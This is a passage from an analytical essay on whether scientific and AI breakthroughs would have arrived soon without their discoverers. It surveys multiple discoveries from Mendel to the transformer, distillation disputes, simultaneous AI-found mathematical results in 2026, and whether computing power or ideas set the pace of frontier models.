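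The other difficulty is that the calculation assumes a constant rate. The computer scientist Richard Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan in effect tested this assumption by running the calculation backwards (Lipton 2011, *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*). They took five famous theorems that two people had proved independently at almost the same time. On average, about 27 years had passed between the clear statement of the problem and its solution. If the chance of a proof had been constant, a second proof should arrive within a year of the first in only about one case in 25. Lipton remained puzzled, because coincidences seemed more common than that in the fields he knew best.

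The mathematician Tim Gowers replied that the post was wrong to assume a constant rate. He said a problem can look hopeless until other results supply the tools for solving it, and then several people may be able to solve it. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Only one person solved it, but Richard Hamilton's earlier work had made it much easier. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, had similarly argued that scientific discoveries in general become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention.

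Another reader of Lipton's post gave an extreme example from knot theory. In the autumn of 1984, four groups sent the same journal announcements of the same result within a few days of each other. The result was a formula for telling knots apart, now called the HOMFLY polynomial, and recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all four groups. According to the reader, mathematicians could easily have found the formula in the 1960s. So the backup rate was close to zero for perhaps 20 years, then rose so high after Jones's work that losing any one of the four groups would have delayed the result by days at most. Jones himself may have been much harder to replace, and the near-tie in 1984 doesn't show how long the world would have waited for his work without him.

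The rate can also fall. Clancy notes that as a field moves on, researchers may become less likely to go back for something they missed. In that case the averages in the table are too short, and some missed ideas would never be found.

### When inventions became possible

In 2026 Potter asked how long inventions had been possible before somebody made them. He used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, to estimate how early people could have built each of 166 inventions. For 90 percent of them, the model's estimate of when the invention became "straightforward" was within 50 years of the actual date. Among inventions made after 1900, 75 percent were within 10 years.

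These results suggest that inventors seldom leave a feasible invention alone for long, and that the gap between feasibility and invention has shrunk. If feasible inventions after 1900 were made at a constant rate, 75 percent within 10 years would mean a rate of about 14 percent a year and an average wait of seven years. But that rate includes the work of the person who made each invention. Without that person, the rate would have been lower and the wait longer, by an amount that depends on their share of the total effort.

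A model's judgement is weak evidence for any of this. Claude has learned from texts written after each invention succeeded, and a step that nobody could see at the time may look straightforward in hindsight. It has also learned from historians, so any agreement between its dates and theirs isn't independent confirmation. Even a correct date would only establish when people could have built an invention, which can be feasible for decades without anyone thinking of it or wanting it enough to pay for the work.

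### Science on two sides of a border

War and politics have occasionally divided researchers into groups that couldn't easily read one another's results. If many other researchers could have made each discovery, the separated groups should keep making the same ones.

Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of science during the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. To see whether the two sides were still doing the same work, Iaria and colleagues translated the titles of papers into English and used a statistical method to score how similar their topics were. They then compared each paper with the five most similar papers from each side.

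Before 1914, a paper published in the United States was about as similar to its nearest counterparts in Germany and the other Central Powers as to its nearest American ones. Once the war began, papers from opposing sides grew less alike every year until the war ended. They didn't fully converge afterwards, though relations between the scientists also remained cold. So the two communities mostly did not make the same discoveries. The study can't give a backup rate because it compares titles, which show what people worked on rather than what they found. The war also gave governments on each side their own reasons to redirect research, which would have made the topics diverge even if every journal had arrived on time.

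The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Clancy draws on a study by Borjas and Doran (2012) of how the collapse of the Soviet Union affected American mathematicians. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school of researchers over four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem that David Hilbert had posed and founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told The New York Times in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet mathematician was able to help, because his colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems.

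These examples support the idea that a whole country can miss a discovery for decades. But if the backup rate were 2 or 3 percent a year for every discovery, most Soviet discoveries should have been unknown in the United States, and their sudden arrival should have transformed American mathematics. Clancy finds little sign of this in Borjas and Doran's data. American mathematicians started citing Soviet papers much more often, yet the total number of papers and the citations they received hardly changed. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached the United States, or Americans had found them independently.

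Two of Lipton's five pairs are well-known cases of independent discovery across the Iron Curtain. Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union each discovered NP-completeness, the fact that a fast method for any one of a large family of hard problems would solve them all. Neil Immerman in the United States and Róbert Szelepcsényi in Czechoslovakia each proved the same long-open theorem about computer memory. One of Lipton's readers objected that journals did get through, so mathematicians on both sides knew which problems the others thought important. That would explain why they worked on the same problems, but not why they solved them at nearly the same time.

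Clancy suggests a better test, which is to count how many of the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart. This would directly measure how often someone else also finds an important idea, over decades in which the first publication did not stop rivals from working on it.

The gaps between civilisations have sometimes been much longer. Greek philosophers had concluded that the Earth is a sphere by the fourth century BC. Chinese scholars generally described it as flat until Jesuit missionaries brought the Greek idea nearly 2,000 years later, even though China had skilled astronomers throughout that time. A discovery that looks obvious afterwards therefore need not have come soon, although the comparison with today is limited because far fewer people did research then.

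### Discoveries that may have come far ahead of their time

Merton thought that discoveries with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton's argument as the claim that these singletons are "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that other people were already on their way to the same discovery when the first person made it. Scientists worry a great deal about priority, and Merton took this as a sign that they know others are close behind.

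This argument is hard to prove because it can explain any singleton. If no rival appeared, one can always say that publication stopped potential rivals. The opposite claim, that nobody else would have made the discovery for decades, is just as hard to prove, because publication may have stopped someone who would have made it sooner.

Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance is one of the few cases where publication didn't stop other people from looking for the same result. He published his experiments with pea plants in 1866, and scientists largely ignored them. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar results, though historians dispute how independent they all were. It took about 34 years for anyone else to get there, which makes Mendel a strong candidate for a discoverer far ahead of his time. But because almost nobody had used his work before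 then, genetics might have started at about the same date without him.

Albert Einstein described the physical effect behind the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and was the forerunner of the laser, in 1917. Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University didn't build one until 1954, 37 years later. Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working out the same principle in Moscow at about the same time, and they shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics with Townes. If Townes had chosen another problem in 1950, the wait would probably have been short. People sometimes cite the 37-year gap as evidence that the maser could easily have come much later still, but the age of the basic theory may mean that the maser was overdue. By the early 1950s physicists also had microwave equipment and experience from wartime radar, and the backup rate had evidently risen.

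Claude Shannon is perhaps the strongest example of the three of someone whose absence would have caused a real delay. In 1948 he published a mathematical theory of communication that defined how much information a message contains. He also proved that every noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, has a maximum rate at which people can send messages with almost no errors. Other people had parts of this theory. Ralph Hartley had proposed a measure of information 20 years earlier, and Norbert Wiener published a related one, also in 1948. The argument for Shannon's importance is that he supplied most of a new field at once, where several researchers might have taken 10 or 20 years to assemble it piece by piece.

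That estimate is plausible, but it rests on comparison with other fields, not evidence from this one. Engineers needed better communication systems whether or not Shannon wrote his paper, so some of them would have kept working on the problem. Historians can search the archives up to 1948 for rivals, and finding none would be decent evidence that nobody was a few months behind him. It would be much weaker evidence about whether someone else would have developed the theory by 1955 or 1960, because by then anyone able to do so had already learned it from Shannon.

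## Which AI breakthroughs had a second discoverer

AI researchers usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, so historians can often date rival discoveries to the day. But dates alone can't show whether the second team would have succeeded without the first, because a team can come second in three ways.

A second lab may discover a result independently, not knowing that anyone else has succeeded. It may replicate the result, working out the details for itself after an announcement has shown that it is possible. Or it may copy the result by following a published recipe, hiring people who did the original work, or training on the original model's outputs. Only independent discovery directly supports the replaceability argument. Replication and copying show how fast a result spreads once somebody has it.

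### Methods from small teams

At least five people or teams discovered backpropagation, the procedure by which almost all neural networks learn. It works backwards from a network's output, one layer at a time, to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. Testing a million connections separately would take about a million runs of the network, whereas backpropagation needs one run forwards and one back. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general calculation in his 1970 master's thesis but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos worked out a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later proposed using it for neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published theirs, *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, in *Nature* in October 1986.

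Hinton told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) that other people had invented versions of backpropagation before Rumelhart, mostly independently, and that he gets too much credit for it. So premise 1 of the replaceability argument is true for one of the breakthroughs most closely linked to Hinton's name. Yet few researchers had taken up the earlier versions. The 1986 paper showed that a network trained with backpropagation develops useful internal features that nobody programmed, which persuaded many people to try it. Werbos could have replaced Rumelhart as the inventor, but in the 12 years before that paper he had not persuaded the field to use the method.

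The variational autoencoder is a clearer case of independent discovery. It is a network that compresses images or other data into a short code and can generate new examples from random codes. It was hard to train because backpropagation can't pass through a random choice. The solution was to write the code as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from outside the network, so that training can still adjust μ and σ. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind in London, posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* 27 days later. Kingma and Welling added a note to their paper saying that the other team had worked independently. Without Kingma and Welling's paper, the method would still have been published less than a month later.

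In 2015 two teams found ways to train networks with more than a hundred layers, which had previously learned worse than shallower ones. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber posted *Highway Networks* on 3 May. Each layer in their design computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

where x is the layer's input, H(x) is what an ordinary layer would produce, and T(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the input passes through unchanged. On 10 December Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft posted *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which dropped the gate and used y = F(x) + x. Their 152-layer network helped them win that year's main image-recognition contest, and nearly every large model since has used their version.

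Kaiming He and his colleagues cited the highway networks paper and described it as concurrent with their own work. The two papers appeared seven months apart, and nobody outside the Microsoft team can tell how much the earlier one influenced the later one. But the order of publication still makes this a good case for replaceability, because without He's team researchers would have had highway networks, a slightly clumsier way to train very deep networks.

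### The transformer

Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* on 12 June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages.

The best translation systems of the time mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each. The fiftieth word has to wait for the forty-ninth, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training sentence together. It turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query with every word's key to get a score for how relevant each is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is

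Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights.

Most of the transformer's parts already existed in 2017. Alex Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (August 2013) used a form of attention to let a handwriting program keep its place in a text. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio applied attention to translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, which cites Graves. Within seven weeks, teams at Facebook and DeepMind had posted related mechanisms for reading from a memory. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata let the words of a sentence attend to one another in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016). All these systems except Facebook's,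 which looked facts up in a stored list, added attention to a recurrent network.

Other researchers were trying to get rid of recurrence. In June 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, for the narrower task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. DeepMind built a translator without recurrence that October. On 8 May 2017, five weeks before the transformer, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook posted another such translator in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Like the transformer, it trained on all the words at once, labelled each word with its position and used attention in every layer of the half that writes the translation. But it combined neighbouring words with convolutions, which process a few words at a time.

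Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a simplified form of the transformer's attention is equivalent to a kind of network Schmidhuber had proposed in the early 1990s. Computers were far too slow then for anyone to discover what such a network could do, so the early date is little evidence of how soon someone else would have invented the transformer if it had not appeared in 2017.

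Nobody had shown that attention could replace recurrence and convolution entirely. Without them, a network has no built-in way to represent word order, so it was reasonable to expect poor translations. Vaswani and colleagues tested the idea on a standard English-to-German task, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Facebook's system had scored 25.2. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the computation, and the larger one scored 28.4. The team also contributed several details that made the design work, including dividing the attention scores by √d and running several sets of attention in parallel.

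Even the transformer's inventors did not know how much it would improve as developers made it larger, which was the most important thing about the design. In "Attention Is All You Need", they tested it on translation and on analysing grammar, and wrote that they hoped to try images and sound.

No other team is known to have built a translator from attention alone before seeing the transformer paper. The closest candidate is *DiSAN*, a network that Tao Shen and colleagues in Sydney built to represent the meaning of sentences, using attention without recurrence or convolution. They posted it in September 2017, three months after the transformer paper. They cited that paper, so their work doesn't count as independent, although three months is short enough that they may have started before it appeared.

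The transformer paper's authors look less replaceable in light of its note on who did what. According to the note, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began the effort, and Noam Shazeer proposed both of the details described above. Uszkoreit had also worked on Parikh's 2016 model, so two of the steps that seem to show the field converging came partly from one person. In *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI* (2024), the journalist Steven Levy reports that colleagues doubted Uszkoreit's idea, as did his father, a well-known computational linguist, and that Shazeer joined after overhearing a conversation in a corridor.

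The transformer may have had only one discoverer, but it arguably had a close substitute. Facebook's convolutional translator was already available and trained quickly on many chips. Somebody would probably have tried removing the convolutions within a year or two, since several well-funded groups were competing for small gains in BLEU score. That estimate is based on how close other papers of the time came to the transformer, because there is no draft or prototype from a rival to confirm it.

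### Discoveries that needed scale

As models grew, fewer teams could afford to be the second discoverer. The cheapest discovery about size was that its benefits are predictable. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, on 1 December 2017, that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fall along a smooth curve as the training data grow. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended this to data and model size together in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, on 27 September 2019. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, posted *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* four months later. Their formula for model size is

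L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of adjustable connections, or parameters, and N_c is a constant. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts its error by about 16 percent.

Kaplan's team cited both earlier papers, so theirs was not an independent rediscovery. One member, Dario Amodei, had also worked on speech recognition at Baidu. The basic finding clearly didn't depend on OpenAI. OpenAI added a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data, and it was willing to spend a great deal of money on the answer.

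OpenAI spent the money on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Tom Brown and colleagues described it in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* on 28 May 2020. The largest comparable model before it, from Microsoft, had 17 billion parameters. A month after the GPT-3 paper, Google posted details of a model with 600 billion parameters, which it must have begun before GPT-3 was announced. But Google's model could only translate, and it used only a small fraction of its parameters for each word. The first published model of the same general kind and size as GPT-3 was PanGu-α, from Huawei and partner institutions in China, on 26 April 2021. By then its developers had had access to a detailed description of GPT-3 for 11 months.

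In training from human feedback, developers ask people which of two outputs is better, train a second network to predict those judgements, and then adjust the model to score well with that network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that this could teach simulated robots to do backflips. Because the two laboratories most likely to have raced each other to the result published it together, nobody can now say whether either would have managed it alone.

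Two teams then applied the idea to text at almost the same time. Florian Böhm and colleagues, in Germany and Israel, used 2,500 human ratings to train a program that summarises news articles, and posted *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* on 3 September 2019. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI posted *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* 15 days later. Neither team could have done its work in response to the other's paper, though both papers came after Christiano's.

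The method later spread in large part because people changed jobs. OpenAI described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in a paper of 4 March 2022. Thirty-nine days later Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, posted its own account of an assistant trained from human feedback. Two of its authors, Amodei and Brown, had also co-written Christiano's paper, so Anthropic's speed is not evidence that researchers without such ties would have done the same.

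Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the steps that lead to correct ones. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company kept the model's full reasoning and training method secret, but published a graph showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released their own reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5.

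DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to have worked independently of each other, but both knew that OpenAI had succeeded and roughly how. Such knowledge helps a company decide which of many expensive experiments to pay for. But DeepSeek's researchers had already used trial-and-error training to improve a model's mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, February 2024), with the same algorithm that later trained R1. DeepSeek might well have built a reasoning model without o1, but later.

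| Breakthrough | First team | Nearest rival | Gap | Was the rival independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Werbos, 1974 | About 4 years | Apparently |
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, 20 Dec 2013 | Rezende and colleagues, 16 Jan 2014 | 27 days | Yes |
| Attention | Graves, Aug 2013 | Bahdanau and colleagues, 1 Sep 2014 | 13 months | Unclear, cited Graves |
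| Very deep networks | Srivastava and colleagues, 3 May 2015 | He and colleagues, 10 Dec 2015 | 7 months | Partly |
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, 12 Jun 2017 | None known; Gehring and colleagues had a substitute | Substitute came 5 weeks earlier | Substitute was independent |
| Scaling laws | Hestness and colleagues, 1 Dec 2017 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 27 Sep 2019 | 22 months | No, built on Hestness |
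| Human feedback for text | Böhm and colleagues, 3 Sep 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, 18 Sep 2019 | 15 days | Yes, after a shared 2017 paper |
| GPT-3 | Brown and colleagues, 28 May 2020 | PanGu-α, 26 Apr 2021 | 11 months | No, replication |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, 20 Jan 2025 | 4 months | No, replication at least |

Nine famous cases can't show how often AI breakthroughs have a second discoverer, for the same reason Merton's list couldn't. Among these nine, the clear independent discoveries are methods that a few people could test with modest equipment, while the two most expensive entries, GPT-3 and o1, had followers but no clear independent discoverer. This pattern could mean that expensive breakthroughs have fewer potential discoverers. It could also mean that companies hide unfinished work, so a rival that was three months from success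 later looks like a replicator.

### What a short catch-up time measures

The time a follower takes to match a breakthrough after its announcement doesn't show how long the breakthrough would have taken without it, though people often cite followers' speed as proof that it was about to happen anyway. If the announcement of o1 in September 2024 helped DeepSeek at all, DeepSeek would have needed more than four months from that date without it. Four months is therefore closer to a minimum for DeepSeek than to an estimate. A different company might have got there sooner, but DeepSeek's speed isn't evidence of that.

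The gap is even less informative if the follower learned from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares this with training by trial and error, using the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest after trial-and-error training, and 72.6 percent after training on examples that R1 had written. Distillation was possible only because someone had already built R1.

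In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). According to an unnamed American official cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, the size of the gap mostly measures how quickly companies can copy, and the Chinese companies would also have slowed down if the American ones had stopped, because there would have been less to copy.

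The accused companies have a reasonable reply. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, and it is common. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. DeepSeek's work before o1 supports them, at least for that company. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so anyone distilling it had much poorer material than DeepSeek had in its own experiment. An accusation made in 2026 doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained a model in 2024.

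Even a company that avoids distillation may benefit from a rival's outputs. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on text from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages in its training data contained some. Since 2023 nobody who trains on the open web has been fully independent of the leading companies. The useful evidence for the replaceability argument is what a rival had working before the announcement, such as DeepSeek's mathematics model of February 2024.

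### A search through 36,113 conference papers

Famous cases leave out ordinary AI research. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for multiple discoveries among all 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main meetings. The method, which Kim and colleagues had tried on physics, pairs papers from the same year if later research has used them in nearly the same way.

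Huang started with 483,809 pairs of ICLR papers. Removing pairs with an author in common left 482,850. Requiring each paper to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers left 334, and requiring both to belong to a recognisable topic left 162. Only four of those pairs were about the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is far rarer in AI than in physics.

The main explanation offered is that AI researchers post preprints. In a field where researchers wait for journals, two teams can finish the same work without knowing it. In AI, a team halfway through its work sees the other's preprint, cites it and presents its own paper as the next step. Huang adds that AI topics go through several generations in nine years, so one of two parallel ideas has time to become the accepted source for the other. Huang also says that many papers look alike only because the teams were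 working on the same benchmark.

If preprints explain the low count, then the count doesn't weaken the replaceability argument, because a team that was halfway through would presumably have finished if the preprint had never appeared.

The count is also too unreliable to support a strong conclusion. Nearly all the pairs disappeared when Huang required three citations, because there was too little information to judge them, not because anyone had compared the papers and found them different. A team that comes second often gets few citations, so the rule probably removes real multiples. The search covered citations within one conference, and Huang could match only 77 percent of the papers to a citation database. Of the rejected submissions, 71 percent never appeared anywhere else. Two ways of running the method at the same settings also ranked individual papers in almost unrelated orders.

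The search also would not have found the best-known pair, the two papers that introduced the variational autoencoder. Kingma and Welling presented theirs at ICLR in 2014, before the study period begins, and Rezende's team presented theirs at a different conference. The one same-topic pair that passed Huang's final check consists of a paper on how robots can judge whether an object will fit into a space and a benchmark for safe robot hands. Their titles suggest that they are different discoveries. The study is stronger evidence that multiples in AI are hard to detect from citations than that they are rare.

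### When two AI systems make the same discovery

In October 2026 AI systems at two rival companies made the same mathematical discovery. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n variables can each be true or false and each condition involves three of them. The task is to determine whether any combination of values satisfies all the conditions. Checking every combination takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that every method needs exponentially many steps, at least about 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero.

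OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows roughly as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists. Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, however small, and the hypothesis is false. The method is of no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with this running time simply checks every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

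OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, and Szeider dates the announcement to 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared early on 27 October GMT, which was still the evening of 26 October in California. It states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that OpenAI's work was independent and concurrent. Other computer scientists had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, but they had read the first ones, so they were not independent discoverers.

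If Anthropic's date is correct, its model can't have learned the method from OpenAI's paper. But the date comes from Anthropic itself, and "no human input" refers only to how the model found the algorithm, which doesn't explain why Anthropic gave it that problem. A rumour that somebody had refuted the hypothesis would have helped considerably, because researchers would have had reason to look for a faster method instead of a proof that none exists. Nothing suggests such a rumour existed, and the two results are probably independent.

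Rumours did play a part in a similar case a month earlier. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said it began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. It then ran about 10,000 AI agents at a cost of millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that news of a result by him and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, reached OpenAI before its model developed the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied to Scientific American (2026) that the company had used the pair's prompt or proofs. Even if he is right, OpenAI was partly responding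 to other people's success, so the speed of its proof is poor evidence of what it would have done without them.

The two 3-SAT results resemble what happened in 1984, when four groups found the same knot formula after Jones's work had made it accessible. The hypothesis had stood for about 27 years. If the chance of refuting it had been a constant one in 27 each year, a second refutation would follow the first within ten days only about once in a thousand times. It is far more likely that the chance was tiny until models became good enough, then rose sharply at both companies at once.

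People who use AI models seem to be seeing the same jump. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two teams that solved the same problem using AI, without knowing of each other. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used a system that lets models propose and criticise solutions, while Ragavan, a doctoral student, directed a model by hand in two-hour stretches. Both teams had heard about the problem at the same talk earlier that month. Ragavan told Hall, a Scientific American reporter, that he now did research in a completely different way than he had two months before.

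When two people independently make the same discovery, it suggests that the problem was within reach of anyone with the right training. Two AI models may both succeed because of what they have in common. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both descend from the transformer, learned from much of the same text and went through similar training in reasoning. Their agreement is strong evidence that neither company was needed to refute the hypothesis in October 2026. But it is not evidence that the transformer or the reasoning model would have arrived without its inventors, because both refutations may have depended on each of those inventions.

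Natalya Samoilova (2026), on the Russian science site N + 1, notes that an internal OpenAI model had already solved 372 mathematics problems that autumn. A good test of how often AI systems make the same discoveries would be to give Anthropic's model those problems without the solutions and count how many it solves. Unlike historians of human discovery, the companies could run this experiment, provided the second model had not already been exposed to the solutions.

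## How far one idea moves the date of a frontier system

The share of an idea's delay that also delays the frontier system, called the pass-through, depends on what else the developer was waiting for, such as chips, data or money.

### Two inputs ready at different dates

Suppose a company needs a new training method and a large cluster of chips, and that training then takes six months. It can't start until it has both, so

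release date = the later of (method ready, chips ready) + 6 months.

If the method is ready in January 2021 and the chips in January 2022, the company releases its model in July 2022. A late method has these effects:

| Method ready | Method's delay | Release | System's delay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None | July 2022 | None | – |
| July 2021 | 6 months | July 2022 | None | 0 |
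| July 2022 | 18 months | January 2023 | 6 months | One third |
| January 2024 | 3 years | July 2024 | 2 years | Two thirds |

The method could arrive up to a year later without delaying the release. After that, each extra month would hold up the release by a month. If the chips had been ready first, even a short delay in the method would have delayed the release by the same amount.

The example treats both inputs as strict requirements, but extra chips can often make up for a worse method, which limits how long a missing idea can delay a company.

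### The case that computing power sets the pace

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power for a model of GPT-4's level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. In *The future of AI is already written*, their essay for the AI company Mechanize, they take this short gap as a sign that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites are in place. If they are right, earlier ideas could have come well after they did without delaying GPT-4. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, could perhaps have come in 2019, as long as the work that built on it had caught up in time.

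But if the chips and the methods were both ready in 2020, somebody should have trained such a model in 2020 or 2021. Nobody did, so something must have been missing. It may have been money, since few companies would have paid for so large a model before GPT-3 showed what a smaller one could do. It may have been time, because even if the world had enough chips in total, a single company still had to gather them in one place. Or the methods may not have been ready after all, in which case a delay in the last of them would have delayed the model by the same amount. We can't tell from Nvidia's revenue which explanation is right.

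The date of 2020 is also based on the computing power that GPT-4 needed with the methods of 2022. If better methods reduce the requirement three- to sixfold a year, as several estimates suggest, a developer using the methods of 2020 would have needed 9 to 36 times as much. So the chips available in 2020 were enough only for someone who already had the methods of 2022.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. This length has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has computing power. In the paper's model, investment in computing power also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, so a shortage of chips slows progress both directly and by delaying those algorithms. This is plausible, but two steady trends over six years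 can't show which one drives the other.

Chips speed up discovery because researchers need them to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With these exponents, halving the chips available for experiments would slow progress by 27 percent, and halving the research labour would slow it by 32 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula illustrates why the effects of chips and ideas can't be fully separated, since a company with fewer chips would also have had fewer good ideas.

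### The case that ideas set the pace

Jared Kaplan, first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated how many operations the training used.

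Kaplan's data also include some older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the three models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from what Anthropic did afterwards, particularly the trial-and-error training that also produces reasoning models.

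These figures are good evidence that a frontier model doesn't always need a much larger training run than the last one. They are weaker evidence that chips were unimportant, because they leave out the computing power used for the experiments that led to the training run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the two contributions separately. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that

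C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, k is how much capability extra computing power buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which a developer had trained with the same methods and data. This gave k = 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

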